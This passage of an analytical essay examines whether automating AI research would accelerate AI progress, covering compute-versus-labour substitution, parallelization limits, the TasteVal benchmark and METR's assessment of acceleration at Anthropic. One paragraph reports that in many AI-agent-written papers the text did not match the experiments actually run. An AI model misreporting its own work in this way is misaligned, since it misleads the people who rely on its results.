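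Progress could also accelerate for a while and then stall, which the paper calls a growth spurt. Suppose training has two stages that use equal amounts of compute, and AI is good at improving only one. Even if AI eliminated the compute needed for that stage, training would become only twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as making a model run faster, and less with new model designs. The benefits might also be narrow, with rapid gains in coding and mathematics but slower gains in work that is harder to score.

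### When AI might automate research

Forecasts of full automation differ by several years, partly because they refer to different milestones. The February 2026 model in METR's *Notes* that gives research labour a weight of at most 0.35 predicts 99% automation in about 2032. The model has only eight parameters. Time horizons have also grown faster since it was published, so an update might well give an earlier date.

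In October 2025 OpenAI set itself the goal of building an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and it repeated that goal in September 2026. Such a system could be very useful even if people still chose the problems and judged the results. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance of reaching a more demanding milestone by the end of 2028: an AI system that can build its own successor without human help.

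The Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* predicted in February 2026 that AI would expand the leading labs' effective workforces from thousands to hundreds of thousands within a year or two. But a larger workforce may not speed up progress proportionally. In a METR study from August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance that growth in effective compute would triple by 2029, and the median superforecaster (someone with a strong forecasting record) gave 8%. Both groups answered before the rapid gains of 2026.

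### Three things abundant ideas could lead to

People who expect automated research to produce many more ideas disagree about what would happen next.

The first possibility is that progress keeps accelerating. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives the software loop about a 50% chance of sustaining acceleration by itself. The corresponding chances are 65% for a loop in which AI designs better chips and 80% for one in which it helps build more of them. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models how such loops reinforce each other and how economic growth pays for more research. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and 5% of the tasks in other sectors makes growth infinite within six years.

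These wider loops could eventually ease a shortage of compute, but they would probably help little with one that began in 2028. A new advanced chip factory takes four to five years to build, so the software loop matters most for the late 2020s.

Research could also speed up once and then be limited by compute. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* quotes Epoch AI as expecting this if research labour and experiments are poor substitutes for each other. Whitfill and Wu found no conclusive answer on whether they are. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, whom Forethought cites as sceptics, doubt that the acceleration would last beyond a tenfold gain in algorithmic efficiency. At the ordinary rate of 3-fold growth a year, that gain would take about two years. A company that achieved it in three months would get a big lead, but its rivals could catch up if progress then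 slowed for everyone.

The third possibility is that candidate ideas pile up because companies lack the compute to test or use them. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme version, in which capability equals min(*A*, *T*) × *T*, where *A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* is training compute. If *T* is 100, improving the algorithms from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000, but improving them from 100 to 1,000 adds nothing. If training compute later doubles, capability rises fourfold, because some of the improvements that had added nothing become useful.

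They offer this to illustrate how badly things could go, and they also suggest how companies might avoid it. Companies may have found so many methods that need large training runs because they expected their runs to keep growing. If compute stopped growing, they could direct AI researchers towards methods that work well in small runs, as university laboratories already do.

### Dividing research among many AI workers

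Forethought's formula accounts for duplicated work, but it sets no limit on how fast progress could become if enough researchers were added. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, a report for Epoch AI, Trammell (2026) argues that this is implausible. For example, he says a robot factory couldn't double its productivity in ten minutes, however many engineers joined it, because they would have to find, install and test improvements over several rounds.

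AI research has steps like this too. If each experiment takes a week and researchers need its result to design the next, they can complete only 52 rounds a year. More chips would let them run more series of experiments side by side, but wouldn't shorten any one series. Researchers couldn't avoid the problem by trying every possible model at once, because there are far too many.

Trammell therefore adds "parallelization technology" to the usual growth model. This includes anything that helps researchers divide work and combine the results, such as software that coordinates teams of AI agents. If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as research inputs grow, the ordinary condition on *r* still applies. If it improves more slowly than research inputs grow but faster than the technology researchers are working on, an explosion still happens but takes longer. If it improves more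 slowly still, automation can speed up progress without making it accelerate indefinitely.

Automated researchers have some advantages over people here. A new copy can start with everything its predecessor knew, and copies can share code and experiment logs without years of training. Automated researchers could also become more capable over time, which would speed up research without adding workers. Trammell expects the advantages of copying and sharing to produce a large one-time jump in how many researchers can usefully work together. No one has measured how quickly this number would rise after the jump, and Trammell suggests testing this by giving the same research problem to larger and larger groups of agents.

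Cunningham and colleagues describe a METR experiment that gives an early indication of how soon extra AI effort stops helping. Agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that people compete to train as quickly as possible. The agents found some improvements cheaply but made little further progress after a few thousand dollars of spending, while humans kept finding improvements at a cost of roughly $2,500 for each 1% gain. The agents' result comes from a single run, so a better agent or a different setup might do much better.

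Copies of one model may also have similar ideas. Trammell points out that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein working with Niels Bohr. If each copy picked one idea at random from the same 1,000, a thousand copies would come up with about 632 different ideas. Ten times as many copies would find nearly all 1,000, which is only 58% more.

Companies could address this by training copies differently or using several models, and Trammell expects AI teams to eventually become more varied than human teams. For now, individual models seem to lean towards particular kinds of research. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of papers written by AI agents, found that 87% of those by OpenAI's Codex were empirical studies, while 79% of those by Moonshot's Kimi Code proposed new methods. Mixing models would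 broaden the range of work, but a company whose best model was far ahead of the others would have to accept weaker researchers.

### Plentiful papers and weak research

The same study tested whether agents can do good research from start to finish. Codex, Kimi Code and Anthropic's Claude Code each wrote three papers on each of 13 topics in computer science, choosing their own ideas and running their own experiments. The 117 papers cost about nine dollars each.

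An automated reviewer that saw only the text gave Claude Code's papers an average of 5.45 out of 10, about the same as human submissions to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Scores fell when AI reviewers could also inspect the code and results. After examining every paper themselves, Zhang and colleagues judged that none was good enough for a top conference. About half had too few experiments to support their claims. The text didn't match the actual experiments in 5% of Codex's papers, 31% of Claude Code's and 77% of Kimi Code's.

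Zhang and colleagues also concluded that compute was not the bottleneck. They had Codex repeat the eight topics that needed GPUs on much more powerful chips, and its average review score fell from 4.51 to 4.26. But they tried the more powerful chips only with Codex, which planned fewer experiments than the other agents and often presented its papers as pilot studies. The result shows that faster chips don't help an agent that plans too little work for them, but it is weak evidence about researchers who have more good experiments than they can run.

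All three agents used models that newer ones have since overtaken. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), an evaluation from August, finds that agents can identify practical approaches, implement them and sometimes match competitive solutions, but not consistently, and that real innovation remains rare. Cunningham and colleagues cite a study in which AI-written research ideas got high ratings compared with human ones, so the agents' weakness seems to be partly in carrying out ideas.

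Papers this cheap don't need to be good on average if a company can produce thousands and reliably pick out the best. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, the automated reviewer favoured 76% of the papers that ICLR had accepted, but also 52% of those it had rejected. If 100 out of 1,000 papers were good, a reviewer with those rates would select 76 good papers and 468 weak ones. AI companies can check a new training method more reliably by training a model with it and measuring the result, but each check uses experiment compute.

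## How far more thinking can replace more experiments

A company with a fixed stock of chips can't keep running more experiments, however many AI researchers it has. But the researchers can think harder to pick more promising experiments, make them smaller, stop failures early, or predict a result well enough to skip the test. The three views differ mainly over how far such thinking can replace experiments. If it can replace most of them, automated research could keep accelerating on the same chips, but if it can replace only a few, the extra researchers will mostly wait for results.

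### A formula for the trade-off

The constant elasticity of substitution function (CES) reduces much of this disagreement to one number. With equal weights on the two inputs, it is:

$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}K^{\rho} + \tfrac{1}{2}L^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}$$

Here *K* is experiment compute, *L* is research labour and *Y* is the resulting pace of algorithmic progress. All three equal 1 today, so *L* = 10 means ten times today's labour. The value of ρ, which can't exceed 1, is disputed. It determines the *elasticity of substitution*, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), which measures how easily one input can replace the other. As ρ approaches 0, the function approaches the Cobb-Douglas form.

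When ρ is negative, there is a ceiling. As *L* grows, *L*^ρ shrinks towards zero and *Y* approaches (½)^(1/ρ), however much labour the company adds. The table shows what happens when labour rises and experiment compute stays fixed:

| ρ | σ | Speed-up from 10× labour | Speed-up from 1,000× labour | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 4.3 | 266 | None |
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 32 | None |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
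| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

After a tenfold increase in labour, the speed-ups at ρ = 0 and ρ = −0.2 differ by only 14%, and nobody can measure algorithmic progress that precisely. After a thousandfold increase, they differ by a factor of three. The gap widens because all the curves start with the same slope and then diverge. For moderate increases, ln *Y* is roughly ½ ln *L* + (ρ/8)(ln *L*)². A thousandfold increase makes ln *L* three times as large as a tenfold increase does, so the term containing ρ becomes about nine times as large. A company's first tenfold increase in AI labour could therefore go well, and the company still wouldn't know whether a ceiling was close.

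Forethought's simulation starts with 900 times as much labour. For its forecast of three years' progress in one year to hold, software must improve at least six times as fast. At ρ = −0.2, 900 times as much labour would speed up software progress about tenfold, before any losses to duplicated work. At ρ = −0.4, the speed-up would stay below sixfold however much labour was added.

The ceiling also depends on how much weight compute gets. METR estimates that compute's share of the total weight is between 0.65 and 0.88. At a share of 0.75, the ceiling for ρ = −0.2 falls from 32 to about 4, so people who agree on ρ can still expect very different results from a million AI researchers.

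The likely effect of losing researchers is good evidence that labour matters now, but not that much more of it would be useful. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) makes the intuitive argument that, since progress would probably slow dramatically if today's researchers were ten times fewer or slower, ten times more or faster researchers should help a great deal. The CES function doesn't support that inference. With a tenth of the labour, the pace falls to 32% of today's at ρ = 0 and to 18% at ρ = −1. The loss is greater at ρ = −1, where extra labour helps less, because neither input can easily replace the other.

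### Evidence from four laboratories

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from how AI companies divide their spending between employees and compute. Compute has become much cheaper relative to researchers. A lab that can easily substitute one for the other should therefore buy far more compute per employee, while a lab that needs them in fixed proportions should keep the ratio the same. They measure σ as the percentage by which compute per employee rises when wages rise 1% relative to the price of compute.

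The data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, and each of the 27 observations is for one company in one year. Using raw compute, Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. That would make compute and labour very good substitutes.

Then they counted experiments at frontier scale instead, dividing each lab's research compute by the compute it used for training. The estimate of σ was −0.10 (standard error 0.18). A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing unless the lab can also run more frontier-sized experiments.

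The reversal comes from how the two prices moved. If the price of compute halves while training runs become four times as large, an experiment the size of a frontier run costs twice as much. Over the period, the labs spent a growing share of their research money on compute. They were therefore spending a larger share on raw compute as it got cheaper, as buyers do when two goods are substitutes, but also on frontier experiments as they got more expensive, which makes sense if the labs couldn't do without them.

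If σ is above 1 and AI does all the research, progress can keep accelerating on fixed chips as long as λ, the exponent for duplicated work in Jones's law, is greater than β, the exponent for ideas getting harder to find. If σ is below 1, sustained acceleration on fixed chips requires β to be negative, meaning that each discovery makes the next proportional gain easier. But if β were negative, human researchers alone could have set off an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

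The weakest data are also the most important. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute in most years, so they took a report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company and year. An error in the level of the ratio would matter little, because the method uses only changes. But holding the ratio constant also holds constant the number of frontier experiments a lab can run. The second estimate therefore depends entirely on how headcounts changed as prices and training runs changed, and those headcounts include sales and operations staff. Many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites, and Whitfill and Wu also had to guess which chips each company was using.

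Whitfill and Wu point out that if raw compute were the right measure, adding the size of training runs to the analysis shouldn't have changed the estimate. The estimate changed enormously, which is evidence against the first model but doesn't make the second one reliable. Rerunning the analysis with different years, companies and wage data gave the same contradiction between the two models. Chan and colleagues, who include Davidson, also call the evidence on compute bottlenecks mixed and say it is unclear whether experiments must grow as frontier training runs do.

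### Epoch's objection and Davidson's answers

Before that study, no one had estimated how easily labour can replace experiments in AI research, so Epoch AI used an estimate from manufacturing. Oberfield and Raval had estimated an elasticity of 0.7 between labour and capital in US factories, which corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson quotes Epoch's argument that if research labour and experiments are complements, software alone can accelerate progress only until compute becomes the bottleneck. Epoch thought an elasticity of 0.7 would be enough to end a software explosion before algorithms became ten times as efficient.

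Davidson accepts that this is the best objection to a software intelligence explosion, but he doubts that the estimate from factories applies. The studies behind such estimates typically cover changes of about twofold in the ratio of labour to capital, while automated research could change it by several orders of magnitude. They also measure the effect of hiring more workers, whereas automated researchers would become smarter and faster as well as more numerous. The median guess of eight AI researchers surveyed by Lifland and Kokotajlo was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one instead of its median one.

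His other answers concern what researchers could do with the chips they have.

Experiments are the scarce input, but a company can run more of them on the same chips as algorithms become more efficient. Sceptics reply that only experiments near frontier scale count, a distinction that reversed Whitfill and Wu's result. Davidson points out that progress continued while experiments near that scale became rarer. Josephson disputes this argument because small experiments kept growing.

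With abundant labour, researchers could choose and design experiments more carefully, abandon each one as soon as it looked hopeless, and optimise all of the code. A washing machine factory has much less to gain from this, so manufacturing data probably overstate how much limited computing power would hold back AI research. But I have found no good measurement of how much computing power an AI company could save this way.

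Over long periods, economies behave as if ρ were close to 0, even though short-run estimates are lower. One explanation, which Davidson takes from Charles Jones, is that businesses eventually invent ways of working that suit the inputs they have. Human organisations take years or decades to do this, but Davidson thinks fast AI researchers might reorganise their research in only days or weeks. They would still need experiments to find out which new methods worked.

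**Other routes to progress.** A CES function with negative ρ assumes that the scarcest input limits research. Davidson suggests that AI companies may need only one of several routes to work, so compute would have to limit all of them to stop progress. Companies could extrapolate from small tests, build better tools around existing models, or have models generate data to train their successors. However, generating and checking training data also uses chips, so a shortage of compute could limit that route too.

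Finally, Davidson argues that the ceilings are implausibly low. Economic estimates of ρ range from about −1.2 to −0.15. If labour and compute have equal weights, these estimates mean that even unlimited superintelligent labour could speed up software progress only 2- to 100-fold. He finds a limit below 10 implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible, so he puts ρ most likely between −0.2 and 0. This range relies on his own judgement, conversations with AI researchers and the equal weights. If compute has three quarters of the weight, a ρ of −0.2 gives a limit of only about 4. He acknowledges that a sceptic could accept a low limit.

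Overall, he estimates a 10–40% chance that effective training compute rises at least 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware. At the usual 3-fold a year, algorithms would take about ten and a half years to improve that much. At ρ = −0.4 with equal weights, that much improvement in one year would be impossible. At ρ = −0.2, it would take roughly a thousand times today's labour, even if ideas didn't get harder to find. His range for ρ is therefore consistent with his probability, but both are tentative, and he presents the note as rough research.

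### When better algorithms make experiments cheaper

Even without a ceiling, a fixed supply of chips weakens the feedback loop, and Ho and Whitfill calculated by how much. They estimated the returns to research, *r*, in three areas of AI, and Chan and colleagues give the central estimates as 1.2 to 1.9. If *r* stayed in that range with no other bottleneck, the pace of progress would increase tenfold within about a year and a half of full automation.

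But when experiment compute is fixed, *r* has to be multiplied by labour's weight, 1 − γ, which those values leave out. Ho and Whitfill estimated the weights from OpenAI's 2024 budget, which included about $700 million for salaries and $1 billion for research compute. That gives compute a share of 59%. Counting only research staff, and including equity and a broader range of research, raises it to about 75%. They settled on two thirds for compute, which leaves one third for labour. This reduces the estimates to between 0.4 and 0.6, which means that progress would slow down after automation.

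Forethought's correction for the same problem reduced *r* by only a quarter. Multiplying by Ho and Whitfill's one third instead would lower *r* from 4 to about 1.3. The correction for hardware scale would then lower it to about 0.75, below the threshold even before Forethought's last reduction, which accounts for software nearing its limits.

The discount assumes that better algorithms do nothing for experiments, and this may be wrong. An extended version of Jones's law can include both effects. Let *a* be the percentage by which a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency raises the research labour that a given set of chips can supply, and *b* the percentage by which it raises the useful experiments they can run. With chips fixed, growth is proportional to:

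$$A^{\lambda[(1-\gamma)a + \gamma b] - \beta}$$

where γ is compute's weight, as before. Progress accelerates if λ[(1 − γ)*a* + γ*b*] is greater than β. Ho and Whitfill's discount corresponds to *a* = 1 and *b* = 0. If *b* is also 1, the discount disappears and *r* returns to 1.2–1.9. If *b* is 0.5, *r* is between 0.8 and 1.3, on both sides of the threshold.

The CES function is not enough by itself, because it describes how labour and experiments combine at one moment and leaves out how today's discoveries affect tomorrow's inputs. But it can replace the Cobb-Douglas part of Jones's law. If better algorithms then raise labour and useful experiments at the same rate, neither becomes scarce relative to the other. Doubling both doubles research input for any ρ, so there is no ceiling even at ρ = −1. A negative ρ limits progress only if useful experiments grow more slowly than labour.

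Whether they keep up depends on which experiments are useful. If researchers only need to test ideas on models of some fixed ability, better algorithms reduce the computing power each test needs every year, and *b* is close to 1. If they need to test near the frontier, *b* is close to 0, because companies use better algorithms to train more capable models, and the tests then need more capable models too. A company could keep its models at their current level and use the computing power it saves for more experiments, but it would then be learning about models that it hoped to replace.

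Chan and colleagues see evidence for both possibilities. Small experiments may reveal little about what works in ever larger runs, as happened with multi-query attention. But researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, and more research might improve these extrapolations. Such research is unusually valuable to a company short of chips, because success would raise *b* for everything else it tests.

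### Taste as a multiplier on compute

Better research taste is like having more experiment compute. A researcher who needs half as many experiments to reach the same result can do as much as one with twice the compute. In the CES function, a taste multiplier *m* turns experiment compute *K* into *mK* and raises any ceiling by a factor of *m*.

Better research taste helps most, proportionally, where compute is the worst bottleneck. Suppose a company already has a thousand times today's labour and its researchers' taste improves by a factor of 2.3. At ρ = 0, the speed-up rises from 32 to 48. At ρ = −0.2 it roughly doubles, from 10 to 20, and at ρ = −1 it rises from 2.0 to 4.6. There could therefore be a limit to how much large numbers of mediocre researchers speed up progress, and better researchers would raise it.

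*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured this multiplier in October. The benchmark's eight research problems include selecting training text and adapting existing models to new tasks. The AI system under test decides which experiments to run and interprets the results. A separate coding agent implements the experiments on a single H100 chip. Every attempt uses the same coding agent, so the tested system's own coding skill doesn't affect the result. Each attempt can use up to 40 hours of chip time.

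Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, with at least two on each problem, and the best human attempt at each problem became the baseline. If an expert needed 40 hours to reach a score and a model needed 20, the model's compute multiplier was 2. Jaffe and Sherburn also compared final scores, on a scale where a deliberately weak solution gets 0 and the best expert gets 1. Five of the 20 models they tested illustrate the trend:

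| Model | Compute multiplier | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| o1 | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 | 0.70 |
| Claude Opus 5.0 | 1.29 | 1.11 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.14 |
| Best human experts | 1 | 1 |

The best model, Opus 5.5, needed 2.3 times less compute than the experts, with a 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37. The interval is wide because results varied greatly between problems. Since GPT-5.2 came out in December 2025, the best models' compute multiplier has doubled about every 3 months, compared with every 14 months before that.

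Final scores showed no such acceleration, doubling about every 14.6 months throughout. Opus 5.5's multiplier corresponds to matching the experts' 40-hour result in about 17 hours, but its score after all 40 hours was only 14% higher than theirs. Both can be true if scores rise quickly at first and then level off, because a slightly higher score can then take many more hours of compute to reach. The saved hours are valuable to a company short of chips, but they don't show that the models can reach results that the experts could not have.

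If taste doubled every three months, it would raise any compute ceiling 16-fold in a year, and the ceiling would soon stop limiting progress. Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into the AI Futures Project's model. The share of simulations in which better taste alone makes AI research speed up repeatedly rose from 51% to 88%, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation. It assumes that the kinds of taste they didn't measure will improve just as fast.

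Cunningham and colleagues' threshold requires research effort to rise by about 15% for each point on Epoch's capabilities index. On the same trend, better taste currently adds about 15% per point to effective experiment compute, but this alone would come close to the threshold only if experiments took up almost the entire research budget and AI directed all of them.

### More thinking between experiments

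Jaffe and Sherburn also tested whether the same model needs less compute when it thinks more. Opus 5.0's multiplier rose from about 0.6 at its lowest reasoning setting to about 1.3 at its highest. They then made it write at least 200,000 tokens between experiments, unless the current one finished first. It searched the literature more widely, predicted results and listed conditions for stopping an experiment early.

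This extra thinking made the model 1.38 times as efficient with compute, though the 95% interval, 0.86 to 2.18, includes 1, meaning no improvement. The total cost of an attempt rose by 53%. More thinking seems to replace some experiments, at least on small problems, but the range of effort was far too narrow to distinguish between values of ρ.

Thinking would replace an experiment most completely if it could predict the result, so that nobody had to run it. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments, given the scores of earlier ones in the same attempt. The naive method was to predict that the next score would equal the last one. Since GPT-4 Turbo, models have closed about half the gap between that method's error and the random variation that no researcher could predict. On the current trend, they would close 90% of it around October 2030, which is slow compared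 with the growth in the compute multiplier. The experiments were also changes to attempts already under way, and their results should be easier to predict than those of a new kind of model.

The transcripts also show a weakness in how models read results. The strongest human experts first measured how much scores varied between identical runs and ignored improvements smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether a result was luck. At a larger scale, this habit could waste a lot of compute on apparent improvements that are only noise.

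### What 40 hours on one chip can't show

DeepSeek-V3's final training run used 70,000 times as many GPU-hours as an entire TasteVal attempt. The benchmark can show whether a model chooses good small-scale experiments, but not whether it can predict which small-scale successes will also work in a large run. If frontier-sized tests are necessary, how far taste can make up for a shortage of chips depends on that ability to predict.

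Every problem also comes with a reliable score that usually takes less than ten minutes to compute, whereas researchers at AI companies often have to invent their own measure of progress. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method for four problems from Opus 5.0, its multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The drop wasn't statistically significant with so few problems, and the comparison puts the model at a disadvantage because the experts always had the score.

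The benchmark also doesn't test the choice of problem, which is a large part of research taste, or require anything really new. Jaffe and Sherburn classified 540 of the models' final submissions and found no component that was new to the literature, either in those or in about 1,600 other experiments from the best attempts. But the experts' submissions contained none either, so a limit of 40 hours of chip time may simply favour skilful use of known methods. Sutskever claims that a few deep ideas will decide progress, and the benchmark hardly tests that kind of research.

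Two other differences could make the results too pessimistic. An average attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert, so a company could afford many more attempts or much more thinking for the same money. The models also had to run one experiment at a time, while AI companies run many in parallel. Jaffe and Sherburn think the multiplier for parallel compute is probably growing faster.

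### Backlogs in other sciences

Many other scientists have found that AI speeds up thinking more than testing. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed over 600 scientists for Google, Google DeepMind and the research group MIT FutureTech. The scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, most of which they spent on more research. They also reported a substantial need to verify AI's output and a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, reports that nearly half had a growing backlog. Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, also reports that AI has helped less in the laboratory.

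A growing backlog of untested hypotheses is what one would expect when labour becomes cheap and experiments don't, but it isn't evidence of a hard ceiling. A backlog can grow at any value of ρ, because when ideas cost almost nothing, it makes sense to produce more than anyone can test and to test only the best. The size of the backlog also doesn't show whether the tested hypotheses have improved. The bottleneck may be worse in biology than in AI, because biologists can't shrink an experiment on living cells the way AI researchers can shrink a model.

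### Measuring the trade-off directly

Ho and Whitfill think researchers have already learned most of what they can from existing data and should run experiments. They suggest randomly assigning compute budgets to groups of researchers and comparing how much each group improves its algorithms. They also want researchers to test whether methods that work in small training runs still work in large ones. Their third proposal is to separate progress in data from progress in model design, which is close to what Patel and Han did in 2026.

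Cunningham and colleagues propose randomising labour as well as compute inside an AI company. Because that would be expensive, they suggest using AI agents in place of some of the people. Their cheapest option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

The managers' answers would help to settle the weights on labour and compute, which are nearly as important as ρ, but would be very little help in estimating ρ itself. With equal weights, doubling labour speeds up progress by a factor of 1.41 at ρ = 0, 1.40 at ρ = −0.2 and 1.33 at ρ = −1, and no manager could tell these differences apart.

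Only a very large change in the amount of research labour could show how far thinking can replace experiments, and AI agents have made such a change affordable. A lab could hold chip time fixed on a set of research problems and vary the amount of AI thinking a thousandfold. In TasteVal, models, coding agents and monitors together cost about $180 per attempt when Opus 5.5 was the researcher, so even a thousand times that would be less than $200,000. If results kept improving by the same amount with each tenfold increase in thinking, a low ceiling on how far it can replace experiments would look unlikely for problems of that size. Extending the result to frontier research would be harder because, as Ho and Whitfill point out, checking whether a method works at frontier scale takes enough compute for a frontier training run, and only a few companies have that much.

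## What the records of AI companies in 2025 and 2026 show

Anthropic and OpenAI have recently disclosed some information about the progress of their own research. METR spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data. Both companies have published how well their models predict text after initial training, and OpenAI has reported how much of its research AI agents can do. Progress clearly sped up at some point in the past year, but people disagree about whether AI labour, better ideas or more compute was responsible.

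### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026, doing about as much work as two and a half full-time people would. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

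The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimates that AECI scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

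Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could fit a single jump when Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos, a larger family than its earlier Opus models, with no lasting change in pace. Adding recent unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9 and made a jump alone hard to believe. dprkay (2026) replotted the data in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a jump followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate also fits well, which would mean the lasting acceleration is real but less than twofold.

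METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably contributed more in late 2025. AI could not yet make major contributions to the most important parts of training without human help. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

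Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. The AECI scores show that progress sped up but not why, so accepting the 80% figure means trusting METR's judgement. Partway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety.

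Anthropic's own estimates were similar to METR's. In August, Anthropic reported publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version had a central estimate just below 2, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold in July.

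### From doubled progress to ten times the labour

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than that, argues Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and hasn't seen the redacted evidence. The argument has four steps:

1. AI has made overall progress about twice as fast.
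2. Overall progress comes from training compute and compute multipliers. If growth in training compute hasn't sped up, compute multipliers must be growing more than twice as fast, perhaps 2 to 3 times.
3. Research labour and experiment compute are equally important, and only labour has sped up. The speed-up in labour must then be the square of the speed-up in multipliers, or 4 to 9 times.
4. Faster progress also uses up easy improvements faster. After several months of this, the required speed-up has risen to about 10 times.

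The number in step 2 depends on how much of past progress came from algorithms. If their share of logarithmic growth was *s*, doubling total growth without faster growth in compute requires algorithms to improve 1 + 1/*s* times as fast. That is 2.5 times for a share of two thirds and 3 times for a share of one half. Cotra starts from this range and widens it to 2 to 3, because the size of the acceleration and AI's part in it are both uncertain.

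AECI offers a rough check. dprkay uses a recent trend of 29 points a year, which implies an earlier rate of about 15. If a doubling of effective compute adds 4.5 points, as on Epoch's index, effective compute grew about 10-fold a year before the acceleration and 87-fold after it. Training compute grew 4-fold a year throughout, so growth in algorithmic efficiency rose from 2.6-fold to 22-fold a year. The logarithm of algorithmic efficiency therefore grew 3.2 times as fast as before, slightly above Cotra's range.

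Step 3 relies on the Cobb-Douglas form. If labour has weight 1 − γ and experiment compute stays on its old path, making multipliers grow *f* times as fast takes *f*^(1/(1−γ)) times the labour. The exponent is 2 only because Cotra sets both weights at one half:

| Labour's weight | Labour needed for multipliers to grow 2× as fast | Labour needed for 3× as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 2.5× | 4.3× |
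| 0.5 | 4× | 9× |
| 0.35 | 7.2× | 23× |
| 0.25 | 16× | 81× |

METR's forecasting model from February gave labour a weight of at most 0.35. The more compute matters, the more labour it would have taken to double progress, which makes it harder to believe that labour alone doubled it.

Step 4 is even more sensitive. Suppose algorithmic efficiency had been growing 3-fold a year and then grew 2.5 times as fast for six months. It would end up 2.3 times as high as otherwise, so further improvements would be harder to find. With equal weights, labour would have to rise by another factor of 2.3^(2β) to keep up the pace. At β = 0.3, this raises the required increase from about 6-fold to 10-fold, which matches Cotra's figure. At β = 1, it raises it to more than 30-fold. Algorithmic efficiency and research inputs both grew about 3-fold a year, which suggests a β near 1, so on Cotra's other assumptions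 the required speed-up could easily be well above ten.

### Whether researchers have become ten times as fast

Cotra's tenfold figure means researchers get ten days' work done in one day, including all their reading, talking and thinking, not that each has a team of ten. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times from internal models, which is surprisingly close to Cotra's figure. But the engineers' earlier report of a fourfold speed-up was very likely an overestimate, and this one could be too.

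An estimate based on the amount of code is lower. Anthropic contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa of METR argues that if the code is as good and as concise as before, this increase implies that coding agents alone made researchers more than twice as productive. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions.

*My picture of the present in AI* works through the same steps in reverse and estimates a speed-up of only about 1.2 times in overall progress. Engineering is part of research labour, labour is one input to algorithmic progress, and algorithms supply perhaps 60% or 80% of overall progress, so a large gain in engineering shrinks at each step. Mowshowitz reports that Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. METR's estimate is far higher, so either labour has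 sped up enormously or something else has helped.

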